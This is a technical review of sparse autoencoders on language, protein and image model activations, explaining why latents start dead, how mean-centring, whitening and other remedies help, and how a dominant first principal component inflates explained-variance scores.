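$$p_i = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same on every token, while the signal varies. Suppose one dimension stays near 1,000 on every token while the others vary by about 1. An encoder weight of 0.01 on that dimension adds about 10 to the score, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10. A signal of around 1 is too small to change the score's sign, so the score has the same sign as the weight on every token.

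To find out how many latents are in this position, one needs the typical sizes of the two parts. The dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector of length $L$ in $d$ dimensions is approximately Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation $L/\sqrt{d}$. Across latents, the shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$. The typical length of $x-\mu$ is $\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension, so the signals have a standard deviation of $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. The ratio of the two is the outlier ratio:

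$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

The number of dimensions cancels, so $\gamma$ is comparable between a model with 512-dimensional activations and one with 4,096. The way the mean is spread across dimensions doesn't affect $\gamma$ either. One dimension with a mean of 1,000 gives the same $\gamma$ as ten dimensions with means of 316.

In practice, a high $\gamma$ comes from a few dimensions that hold nearly the same large value on every token. Massive activations are different because they occur at only a few token positions.

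### Two formulas for the share of dead latents

A latent is dead by ReLU if its score is never positive. Over $N$ tokens, the largest of $N$ Gaussian signals is roughly $C$ standard deviations, where

$$C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)$$

and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a Gaussian distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations. For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is about 4.26. If a latent's shift is further below zero than that, no token is likely to push its score above zero. Shifts are spread $\gamma$ times as widely as signals, so the share of latents with such a shift is

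$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 5$ and all values measured in signal standard deviations, the shifts have a standard deviation of 5. A latent with a shift of −3 has a positive score on about one token in 740, and a latent with a shift of −6 has one on about one token in a billion. About 20 percent of latents have shifts below the cutoff of −4.26.

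In a TopK SAE, a latent is also dead if its score is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest. When $\gamma$ is high, the shifts differ so much between latents that the signals hardly change the ranking, and nearly the same $k$ latents win on every token. A latent has to beat the $k$-th largest shift among all $n$ latents. That bar lies $t_k$ standard deviations above the average shift, where $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$, or 2.42 for $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents. A good signal can make up a gap of at most $C$, which gives

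$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With $\gamma = 5$ the bar is at 12.1, so only latents with a shift above about 7.8 ever fire. These are the two formulas worked out for $k = 64$, 8,192 latents and 100,000 tokens:

| $\gamma$ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK | Latents that ever fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% | about 1,300 |
| 5 | 20% | 94% | about 480 |
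| 15 | 39% | 98% | about 135 |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% | 64 |

The TopK column includes the latents that are dead under ReLU, because a latent whose score is never positive can't reach the top $k$. In the limit, half of the random encoder rows point away from the mean and are dead under ReLU, and with TopK only the $k$ latents best aligned with the mean ever fire.

The number of test tokens matters much less here than for rare latents. At $\gamma = 5$, increasing it from 10,000 to a million lowers the TopK figure from 95 to 93 percent, because the largest signal grows very slowly with the number of tokens.

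For large $\gamma$, the predicted share of dead latents approaches $1-k/n$, which with 1,024 latents is 98.4 percent at $k = 16$ and 96.9 percent at $k = 32$. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports 97.7 and 96.5 percent on similar directions. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod attribute these deaths to competition between similar directions, but a large mean alone would give almost the same numbers. The match is only suggestive, because they counted dead latents after training rather than before it.

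The TopK formula is roughly accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3. At lower values, the signals also add to the spread of the scores, which raises the threshold by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+1/\gamma^2}$, so the formula predicts too few dead latents. At $\gamma = 1$ it predicts 3 percent, but using the higher threshold gives about 20 percent. The ReLU formula doesn't have this problem and predicts practically zero.

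### Tests of the formulas

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial activations, where they could set $\gamma$ directly. The number of dead latents always rose with $\gamma$, and the ReLU formula closely matched the counts. The pattern held for SAEs from 10 to 100 times as wide as the activations and for $k$ from 5 to 100. It also held whether they changed $\gamma$ through the mean or the spread, so the number of dead latents depends on the ratio between them.

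They then measured $\gamma$ and the share of dead latents in randomly initialised SAEs for 454 combinations of model and layer. With no fitted parameters, the rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for ReLU deaths and 0.89 for TopK deaths, where 1 would mean they always rose together. However, a rank correlation only tests the ordering, and layers of the same model are not independent cases. Only 39 of the 454 combinations come from GPT-2 or Pythia, including five from Pythia-70m.

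The ReLU formula overestimates deaths on some layers because real signals aren't always Gaussian. The clearest failures are in the protein models ESM3 and ESM2-650M, where layers with $\gamma$ between 5 and 15 have 5 to 15 percent fewer ReLU deaths than predicted. At layer 29 of ESM3, the largest of 100,000 signals is typically 8.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a Gaussian. A latent with a shift of −6 would be dead under the Gaussian assumption, but here a few extreme tokens make it fire. The formula is a good approximation when excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is 0 for a Gaussian, is below about 0.3. Above that, it works better as an upper bound.

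It is best to scale every token's activation to the same length before computing $\gamma$. Scaling multiplies all the latents' scores on that token by the same factor, so it can't change which latents score highest. Without scaling, a few very long activations inflate $\sigma$ more than $\mu$, which makes $\gamma$ too low. On GPT-2, scaling raised the measured $\gamma$ by a median factor of 2.5. On one image model, the unscaled $\gamma$ was actually lower in layers where more latents died.

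### How latents recover during training

A dead latent gets no gradient of its own from the main loss, so it can revive only if other weights change. Simon and colleagues studied this on artificial 50-dimensional activations, each combining five of 100 known directions with a constant offset. At $\gamma = 20$, latents that were merely outranked revived within about 200,000 training steps. Some latents whose scores were always negative were still dead after 2 million steps, or about 8 billion samples.

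Outranked latents revive quickly because the winning latents learn to reconstruct the mean. The winning latents all point partly along the mean, and at first their activations grow to reconstruct it. Once they have done so, their activations shrink again, which sharply lowers the activation needed to reach the top $k$, and other latents become active. The shared bias $b$ doesn't need to change for this to happen. When Simon and colleagues froze $b$, the outranked latents revived almost as fast as when it was trained.

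Lowering the threshold does not help a latent whose score is always negative. But the SAE subtracts $b$ before encoding, which changes the shift from $w_i\cdot\mu$ to $w_i\cdot(\mu-b)$. As $b$ approaches the mean $\mu$, the shift approaches zero and the latent can respond to its input. When $b$ was frozen, all of these latents stayed dead for the whole run.

The trouble is that $b$ learns slowly, for two reasons:

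- The gradient on an encoder row contains the factor $x-b$, which is large when the mean is large, and the gradient on a bias has no such factor. A small change in the encoder weights therefore has a large effect on the scores, while $b$ has to travel the whole distance to $\mu$.
- The live latents learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes most of the error that would have moved $b$. When Simon and colleagues froze all the other weights at $\gamma = 20$, $b$ covered about 99 percent of the distance in 120,000 steps. In normal training it had covered only 87 percent after a million.

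At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, $b$ had covered only 50 to 70 percent of the distance after 2 million steps, and 75 to 90 percent of latents were still dead. While $\gamma$ determines how many latents start dead, the length of the mean also strongly affects how long they take to recover. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and both start with about 98 percent of latents dead. The mean has a length of about 80,000 for AlphaFold3 and about 500 for ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98 percent of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83 percent on ESM3.

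An optimiser like Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, however large the gradient is. At a learning rate of 0.001, 100,000 steps can move a weight by about 100, which is very little when the mean is in the tens of thousands.

AuxK doesn't solve this. It applies the ReLU before reconstructing the error, so a dead latent with a negative score contributes nothing and gets no gradient. It doesn't make $b$ learn faster either. But it does reduce the number of ReLU deaths by preventing new ones, which happen when some winning latents shrink their activations too much and their scores become always negative. At $\gamma = 20$, these new deaths offset half of the revivals among outranked latents, and at $\gamma = 30$ nearly all of them. AuxK gives outranked latents a gradient that helps keep their scores positive. This prevented almost all the new deaths up to a $\gamma$ of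 about 20 but hardly any at 30, where most of the always-negative latents had been so from the start.

Ghost gradients also failed to revive latents that were dead because of a large mean. Simon and colleagues suspect that the exponential in ghost gradients gives almost no gradient when a score is very negative.

### Mean-centring

If the SAE is slow to learn the mean, the obvious fix is to set $b$ to the mean before training starts. This makes every shift zero and adds no computation at run time. In tests by Simon and colleagues, it cut the share of latents dead at initialisation from 83 percent to almost none on ESM3 and from 98 percent to under 5 percent on AlphaFold3. At layer 24 of ESM3, about 75 percent of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25 percent with AuxK. With this centring, the share stayed near zero throughout training.

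The latents that centring kept alive were useful. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one ESM3 latent that detected them well. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents covered 100 concepts, and an uncentred one with 8,192 covered 73. This is much stronger evidence for centring than a lower dead count, because a method can keep latents active without making them useful.

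In four of the 19 models Simon and colleagues studied, a few extremely long activation vectors pulled the average far from the typical token. At layer 16 of ModernBERT, a recent language model, centring on the average raised the share of latents that started dead from 55 to 89 percent. Simon and colleagues instead centre on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, because a few extreme tokens barely move it. Centring on the geometric median left no dead latents at that layer. The choice makes no practical difference in the other 15 models, which include GPT-2 and Pythia.

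Researchers had centred activations before, but inconsistently. Bricken and colleagues started $b$ at a typical activation in 2023, whereas Anthropic's April 2024 recipe dropped the subtraction of $b$ from the encoder. According to the $\gamma$ analysis, both choices could work because the difference between them is small on a model with a low $\gamma$.

### Variance packed into few directions

Latents can also start dead when the mean is zero. The variance of a latent's score depends on how its encoder row lines up with the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose nearly all the variance lies along PC1. A latent's score on a token is then roughly the token's position along PC1 multiplied by the latent's weight on PC1. TopK selects the latents with the largest positive weights when the position is positive, and those with the most negative weights when it is negative. Only about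 $2k$ latents are ever selected, and the rest are dead by TopK.

The genomic model Evo1 comes close to this, since four of its 4,096 principal components hold 99 percent of the variance. Centring lowered the share of latents dead at initialisation from 96 to 73 percent, and Simon and colleagues found that about 58 percent were still dead after training.

A milder version occurs in language models, in the outputs of attention layers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how evenly activations spread over their dimensions using the effective rank:

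$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j \log q_j\Big), \qquad q_j = \frac{s_j}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Here $s_j$ is the $j$-th singular value of the centred activations, which is proportional to the standard deviation along the $j$-th principal component. If all $d$ directions vary equally, the effective rank is $d$, and if only one varies, it is 1. In the large models they studied, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60 percent of their dimensions, compared with about 90 percent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The middle layers of the small models look similar, with 768 dimensions in each case:

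| Model | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160m | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |

They attribute much of the low rank to the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs, which compresses them further. The heads also write to overlapping subspaces, so together they cover fewer dimensions than the sum of their sizes.

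SAEs trained on attention outputs have many more dead latents. Wang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and $k = 32$ on the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in 10 million tokens:

| Layer | Effective rank, attention | Dead, attention | Effective rank, residual | Dead, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 90.3% | 3,664 | 6.7% |
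| 15 | 2,506 | 79.9% | 3,611 | 45.7% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 70.5% | 3,634 | 0.3% |

The attention columns support the idea that low rank kills latents. In the residual columns, however, the three layers have nearly the same effective rank, yet almost half the latents died at layer 15 and almost none at layer 23. Something other than effective rank must explain that difference. A high $\gamma$ at layer 15 is one possibility, but nobody seems to have checked it. Wang and colleagues say they found a strong correlation and that the causal mechanism is unresolved.

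### Whitening and subspace initialisation

PCA whitening removes the imbalance in variance by subtracting the mean, rotating the activations onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation, so that every direction has a variance of 1. In tests by Simon and colleagues, it left no dead latents at initialisation on any model, including Evo1. When they equalised Evo1's variances gradually, the number of dead latents fell steadily and reached zero a little over halfway to full equalisation, which is good evidence that the concentration of variance causes the deaths. Dividing each original coordinate by its standard deviation still left 49 percent of latents dead at initialisation on Evo1, because it doesn't remove the correlations between coordinates.

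A drawback of whitening is that it can change the SAE's reconstruction objective. If training measures the error on whitened activations, a direction that had almost no variance before whitening counts as much as PC1. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) avoided this by converting the reconstruction back to the original scale before computing the error. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160m and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with and without whitening.

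Even so, explained variance fell from 83.7 to 79.4 percent in the TopK SAEs, averaged over both models and all settings. Accuracy on 35 yes-or-no classification tasks, using only the best latent for each, rose from 75.4 to 80.9 percent. Whitening therefore seems to make individual latents more useful but reconstruction worse. Sarawatula and Klindt don't report how many latents were dead, so we can't tell from their results whether reviving latents contributed to these changes.

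Active Subspace Initialisation, proposed by Wang and colleagues, changes the starting weights rather than the data. It draws random decoder directions, projects them onto the principal components with the most variance (768 of 4,096 by default) and gives the encoder the same directions. On the attention output of layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with $k = 50$, it reduced the average number of dead latents from 16,144 out of 32,768 to 4, compared with 55 for AuxK. Normalised error was 0.334 for the standard SAE, 0.322 with AuxK and 0.317 with the new initialisation. The choice of directions matters, because projecting onto a random subspace of the same size made all the results worse.

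On Evo1, the method's usual subspace still contains one dominant direction. Simon and colleagues got few dead latents only by shrinking the subspace to one or two dimensions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary. The method also brought very little improvement on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, where the variance is already well spread.

### How far this applies to GPT-2 and Pythia

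The two geometric causes explain few of the dead latents in SAEs trained on small language models. Simon and colleagues classify GPT-2 and Pythia as low-$\gamma$ models and report that centring made very little difference to the SAEs they trained on them. The Pythia model in that comparison was Pythia-410m. They included Pythia-70m only in the measurements at initialisation and trained no SAEs on it.

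Some latents can start dead even when $\gamma$ is low. For each model, Simon and colleagues list the layer with the most dead latents after centring. Before centring, 3.6 percent of latents in that layer were dead by TopK on Pythia-70m, 10.3 percent on Pythia-410m and 32.7 percent on GPT-2. After centring, none were, and since these were the worst layers, the same is true of every other layer they measured in these models. With the corrected bar, death rates like these correspond to a $\gamma$ of about 0.7 to 1.2. At such values, almost no latent always scores negative. The dead latents are dead because other latents outrank them, so they should revive early in training unaided, which explains why centring makes so little difference to the finished SAE.

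Concentrated variance isn't a likely cause either, at least in the residual stream. Simon and colleagues found that centring was insufficient only where the effective rank was below about 2 percent of the dimensions, and they measured 37 percent for Pythia-70m and 46 percent for GPT-2. (They compute it from variances instead of standard deviations, which always gives a lower figure than Wang and colleagues' formula unless the spread is perfectly even.)

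Pythia-160m may be only an apparent exception. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 holds 93 percent of the variance at its layer 4, but that variance may come from massive activations at a few token positions. If so, latents aligned with PC1 win on those tokens and have no special advantage on the others. Wang and colleagues excluded activations of extreme length from their calculation, which would explain why they found an effective rank of 86 percent for the same model's middle layer.

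The way deaths change with $k$ also suggests causes other than geometry. A larger $k$ lowers the activation a latent needs to be selected, so fewer latents should start dead. At $\gamma = 1$ with 4,096 latents, raising $k$ from 16 to 128 cuts the predicted share of dead latents about sixfold. The attention SAEs on Llama fit this pattern, as deaths at layer 15 fell from 79.9 to 25.6 percent between $k = 32$ and $k = 128$. But *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports far more deaths at $k = 128$ than at $k = 16$ for TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70m. The collapse that Lim and colleagues saw at $k = 256$ is also the opposite of what geometry predicts. In both cases, the latents must have died, or failed to revive, because of something that happened during training.

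Simon and colleagues describe three ways latents can die during training. Strong sparsity pressure is the best supported. On activations from an image generator, a centred ReLU SAE started with no dead latents and ended with about 80 percent dead under the heaviest L1 penalty they tried. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but Simon and colleagues say that lowering $k$ during training can have the same effect.

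Too high a learning rate may also cause dead latents, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. In the paper's own sweep of learning rates over two orders of magnitude on artificial activations, centred SAEs never had more than 6 percent of latents dead.

The remaining candidate is stale momentum. Adam divides each step by a running average of the size of past gradients, and this average decays toward zero while a latent is inactive. With Adam's usual settings, the first step after a long inactive period is about three times the learning rate, which may be enough to make the latent inactive again. SparseAdam, a variant, updates a latent's averages only when the latent gets a gradient. In SAEs with a million latents on Llama's attention outputs, Wang and colleagues combined SparseAdam with their initialisation and reduced the share of dead latents from 87 percent to under 1 percent.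 The initialisation alone still left many latents dead, so SparseAdam helped substantially at that size. Neither they nor Simon and colleagues tried SparseAdam on Pythia-70m, where an SAE is small enough that the test would need little compute.

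## Splitting explained variance by direction: what a high score can hide

An SAE can have almost no dead latents and still reconstruct activations much worse than its explained variance suggests. In the middle layers of many language models, the first principal component accounts for most of the variance, so explained variance mostly reflects how well the SAE reconstructs that direction. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on ten models and measured how much error this hides.

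### Massive activations and PC1

In each passage of text, one or a few tokens have enormous values in a few dimensions of the residual stream. The first token is usually one of them. According to Delisle and Tan, early MLP layers write these massive activations to create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention whatever they mean. (An attention head's weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing to look up needs somewhere harmless to put them.)

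Variance squares deviations, so a few such tokens can create a dominant PC1. Suppose one dimension is 1,000 on 1 percent of tokens and 0 on the rest, and all the other dimensions together have a variance of 400. The variance of that dimension is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900. PC1 then lies along that dimension and accounts for 96 percent of the total variance.

The outlier ratio $\gamma$ in this example is only about 0.1, because the mean has a length of 10 and the overall spread is about 101. If the dimension were 1,000 on every token instead, it would have no variance, so PC1 would be some other direction and $\gamma$ would be 50. A constant offset therefore raises $\gamma$ without affecting PC1, while rare spikes affect PC1 without raising $\gamma$ much. If a share $p$ of tokens has the spike, the spikes alone can't raise $\gamma$ above $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, however large they are.

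This is how Pythia can have both a low $\gamma$ and a dominant PC1. The two measurements also weight the spikes differently. Simon and colleagues scale every token's activation vector to the same length before computing $\gamma$, so a massive token counts no more than any other, while Delisle and Tan compute PC1 from unscaled activations.

The tokens with spikes differ between models. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each passage, PC1's share of the variance fell from 96.7 to 3.9 percent in GPT-2 small, but only from 92.4 to 88.2 percent in Pythia-160m. Consistent with this, they found unusually long activations on 1.4 percent of tokens in GPT-2 (about one per passage) and 2.9 percent in the larger Pythia-1.4b (about two per passage). Neither test included Pythia-70m.

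PC1 holds very little information about the text. On four text classification tasks, simple classifiers using GPT-2's full activations were right 80.0 percent of the time, and removing PC1 made no difference. Using PC1 alone, they were right 38 percent of the time, which is little better than guessing.

PC1 still matters for the model's predictions. Fixing it at its average value raised GPT-2's loss from 3.93 to 4.73. Replacing it with its average at the same token position raised the loss by only 0.004, so almost everything GPT-2 uses along this direction depends on position alone. In Pythia-160m, replacing PC1 with its position average raised the loss by 0.08, as one would expect if some of the model's spikes occur at less predictable positions.

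### The two parts of FVU

FVU splits exactly into a part along PC1 and a part for everything else. Let $v_1$ be the unit vector along PC1, $w_1$ its share of the variance, and $e = x - \hat{x}$ the reconstruction error. Write $e_\perp$ for the part of the error perpendicular to PC1. By Pythagoras,

$$\|e\|^2 = (v_1\cdot e)^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2$$

If the total variance is $V$, then $w_1V$ of it lies along PC1 and $(1-w_1)V$ lies outside. Dividing the average error by $V$ gives

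$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\frac{\mathbb{E}(v_1\cdot e)^2}{w_1V} + (1-w_1)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\|e_\perp\|^2}{(1-w_1)V} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3 percent of all error. Dropping that term leaves

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

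Their Pythia-70m SAEs take activations from layer 3 of the deduplicated model and have 2,048 latents with $k = 64$. PC1 accounts for 81.9 percent of the variance at that layer. Total FVU is 0.0204, which gives the usual EV score of 98.0 percent. The formula predicts a content FVU about 5.5 times as large, and the measured value is 0.1125. The SAEs therefore explain 88.7 percent of the variance outside PC1.

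The gap is wider in the other models, where PC1 has a larger share:

| Model and layer | PC1 share | EV | EV outside PC1 | Content FVU / total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 81.9% | 98.0% | 88.7% | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 6 | 93.1% | 99.0% | 85.1% | 14.5 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% | 31.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 14 | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% | 891.5 |

Qwen has the highest EV in the table but the lowest score outside PC1, and the reverse is true for Pythia-70m. All the SAEs use 64 latents per token and have four times as many latents as dimensions, but those 64 latents reconstruct 3,584 dimensions in Qwen and only 512 in Pythia-70m. This probably explains some of the difference in content FVU.

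The PC1 column also shows the EV of an SAE that reconstructed PC1 perfectly and nothing else, which would be 81.9 percent on Pythia-70m. Because PC1 accounts for so much of the variance, small differences near the top of the scale matter. If two SAEs on this layer reconstruct PC1 equally well and have EVs of 97 and 98 percent, their EVs outside PC1 differ by about 5.5 percentage points.

An experiment on the image model DINOv2 provides direct evidence that massive activations cause the gap. Delisle and Tan gave the model an extra token and redirected the output of 50 neurons to it, which moved the massive values out of the image patches. PC1's share of the patch variance fell from 96.2 to 4.0 percent. The EV of SAEs trained on the patches fell from 98.7 to 58.5 percent, while the score outside PC1 fell only from 65.7 to 57.1 percent.

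### Comparison with PCA and splice cost

A content FVU of 0.11 is hard to judge without a baseline. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the natural choice because it is the best way to describe activations with a fixed set of directions. Delisle and Tan tested two versions with 64 coefficients outside PC1. Fixed PCA uses the next 64 principal components for every token. Adaptive PCA chooses the 64 components with the largest squared values for each token.

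| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.336 | 0.211 | 0.116 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.439 | 0.304 | 0.151 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.316 |

(The SAE figures differ slightly from those above because this test used one seed and different tokens.)

Adaptive PCA is the fairer comparison because, like an SAE, it selects directions separately for each token. The Pythia-70m SAE leaves 45 percent less content error than adaptive PCA, so its learned directions are considerably better as a set than the principal components. The SAE also has four times as many directions to choose from. PCA does best on Pythia-70m, where 64 components are an eighth of the total, so this model is the easiest of the four for any method to describe with 64 numbers.

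Splicing the autoencoder's reconstruction into Pythia-70m raises the model's cross-entropy loss by 0.176 nats, from 4.54 to 4.72. The probability it gives to the correct next token therefore falls by about 16 percent on a typical prediction. The loss increase is 0.159 nats on Pythia-160m, 0.115 on Qwen and 0.081 on GPT-2.

Pythia-70m therefore has the best score outside PC1 of the four models, but also the largest increase in prediction loss when its reconstructions are spliced in. Content FVU corrects for one dominant direction but still weights the remaining directions by their variance, which prediction loss doesn't do. The loss increases come from one seed per model and about 18,000 predictions each, so the smaller differences between models may not be reliable.

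### Training with PC1 removed

If PC1 says little about the text, the SAE doesn't need to spend latents on it. Delisle and Tan propose a method they call bypass, which handles PC1 separately:

1. Subtract the mean activation, and compute PC1 from a sample of 50,000 activations.
2. Remove each activation's component along PC1 and train the SAE on the remainder, $x_\perp$.
3. When reconstructing, add the mean and the exact PC1 component back:

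$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + \mathrm{SAE}(x_\perp) + \big[v_1\cdot(x-\bar{x})\big]\,v_1$$

The language model still receives the signal it uses for attention sinks. The benefit comes mostly from how a TopK SAE treats massive tokens. When a token's value along PC1 is in the thousands, any latent whose encoder row points even slightly toward PC1 gets a very high score. On such tokens in GPT-2, about 63 of the 64 active latents had decoder directions with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.1 to PC1, compared with only about three on ordinary tokens.

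| Model | Reduction in content FVU | Reduction in splice cost | Alive latents, standard | Alive latents, bypass | Dictionary size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.9% | 0.6% | 2,016 | 2,035 | 2,048 |
| Pythia-160m | 1.4% | 7.8% | 3,046 | 3,066 | 3,072 |
| GPT-2 small | 2.2% | 8.3% | 2,962 | 3,070 | 3,072 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.9% | 43.8% | 5,098 | 7,638 | 14,336 |

Delisle and Tan count a latent as alive only if it fires on more than about one token in 1,065, measured on 106,496 training tokens, so the 32 Pythia-70m latents that fall below this threshold without bypass may fire rarely rather than never.

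On Pythia-70m, bypass improves reconstruction by only 0.9 percent. Even that is partly an artefact, because bypass uses 65 numbers per token (64 latents and the PC1 component) and the standard SAE uses 64. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan repeated the training with $k = 63$ to equalise the totals, and found that the extra number improved reconstruction by about half a percent. If it has the same effect on Pythia-70m, it accounts for more than half of the improvement there. On Qwen, bypass kept 99.4 percent of its improvement when the totals were equal.

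Qwen also gained about 2,500 alive latents. PC1 affects its ordinary tokens too, since on average 27 of their 64 active latents were partly aligned with PC1. A dominant PC1 can therefore waste a large part of a dictionary, but in Pythia-70m it mainly distorts the score. (Bypass has a much larger effect on which of the most influential latents recur across seeds.)

### How text and preprocessing change the score

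The same SAE can get very different EVs on different text. Delisle and Tan scored a public SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160m, with 32,768 latents and $k = 32$, on passages of three lengths:

| Passage length and tokens scored | PC1 share | EV | EV outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens, all | 87.6% | 97.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 tokens, without the first | 80.0% | 96.0% | 79.7% |
| 512 tokens, all | 66.6% | 93.7% | 81.1% |
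| 512 tokens, without the first | 55.0% | 91.4% | 80.9% |
| 2,049 tokens, all | 33.0% | 88.1% | 82.2% |

Each passage has only a few massive tokens, so they make up a smaller share of the data when passages are longer. EV drops by almost 10 points from the top row to the bottom row, although the score outside PC1 rises slightly. Someone who compared this SAE on long passages with another SAE on short ones could easily rank the two in the wrong order.

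Normalisation has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues compute the error on activations scaled to length 1, so massive tokens don't get extra weight. Measured this way, their public GPT-2 SAE with about 32,000 latents has an EV of 82.3 percent overall and 81.8 percent outside PC1. On unscaled activations, the same SAE's content FVU is 10.9 times its total FVU.

By EV, that SAE looks much worse than Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs, at 82.3 against 99.6 percent. Outside PC1 the gap is only about four points, and the public SAE uses half as many latents per token. (The two also read different layers.)

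Normalising makes the score more informative, but it doesn't seem to produce a better SAE. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs on activations scaled to length 1, then restored the original lengths before scoring. Content FVU was 0.138, compared with 0.137 for standard training, and the model's loss with the SAE spliced in was slightly higher.

Another option is to filter out activations with unusually large norms, which can lower EV without any change to the SAE. On one public SAE for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, excluding 0.8 percent of tokens lowered EV from 77.5 to 67.1 percent. The SAE was trained without such tokens, but it still reconstructed their PC1 component well enough to raise the overall score.

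Content FVU was also misleading in this case. It was 20.8 with the massive tokens and 0.34 without them, because the SAE had never trained on those few tokens and made huge errors on them outside PC1. An SAE trained without massive tokens should also be scored without them.

Filtering during training is also risky if someone later replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs without activations whose norm was more than ten times the median. On ordinary tokens, content FVU improved slightly, from 0.136 to 0.134. But when they used these SAEs to replace every activation, the model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for standard SAEs. The obvious remedy is to keep the original activations for tokens above the norm cutoff.

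Whitening can make total and content error move in opposite directions. On GPT-2, it lowered content FVU by 1.6 percent but raised total FVU by 13 percent. Saraswatula and Klindt found that whitening lowers explained variance, but they didn't separate content error from total error, so the drop may partly reflect worse reconstruction of PC1.

### Published scores for layer 3 of Pythia-70m

Published EVs for this layer range from 68 to 99.7 percent. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the highest values in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, which tests whether SAEs separate known properties such as tense and sentiment. They trained SAEs on 382,459 short sentences generated from a grammar and scored them on 1,007 more. They also scored a public ReLU SAE that Marks and colleagues had trained on ordinary text.

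| Source | SAE | Latents | L0 | EV | Text and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delisle and Tan | TopK | 2,048 | 64 | 98.0% (88.7% outside PC1) | WikiText passages of up to 128 tokens, first token included, mean subtracted |
| Chaudhry, Yano and Monod | TopK | 4,096 | 16 | 68.0% | Variance of the errors, which ignores any error common to all tokens |
| Chaudhry, Yano and Monod | TopK | 4,096 | 32 | 76.0% | Same |
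| Chaudhry, Yano and Monod | TopK | 4,096 | 128 | 90.4% | Same |
| Li | Public TopK | 32,768 | up to 16 | 87.5% | FVU with the mean subtracted |
| Individual researcher's log | TopK | — | 8 | 80.7% | About 51,000 tokens, after training on 10 million |
| Mueller and colleagues | TopK | about 5,000 | 128 | 93.6–94.4% | Generated sentences |
| Mueller and colleagues | ReLU | — | 33–46% of latents | 99.5–99.7% | Generated sentences |
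| Mueller and colleagues | Public ReLU | — | 0.2% of latents | 99.5% | Generated sentences |

(The first ReLU row also covers SpADE, a design that scores latents by distance, which Mueller and colleagues trained in the same way. The width of their TopK SAE is an estimate from the share of latents that fire.)

The ReLU and SpADE scores near 99.7 percent mean very little because at least a third of the latents fire on each token. If these SAEs are as wide as the TopK one, well over 1,000 latents are active for an activation with 512 dimensions, which makes reconstruction trivial. The sentences are also short, so if the scores include first tokens, massive activations probably have even more weight here than in 128-token passages.

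Reconstructing PC1 alone would explain 81.9 percent of the variance in Delisle and Tan's activations. Three of the scores in the table are below that, so on similar activations those SAEs would have to have reconstructed PC1 itself badly. Li's 87.5 percent is above it, but on such activations would imply a content FVU of about 0.69, far worse than even fixed PCA with 64 components. More likely, PC1 had a smaller share of the variance in these studies because of longer passages or different preprocessing.

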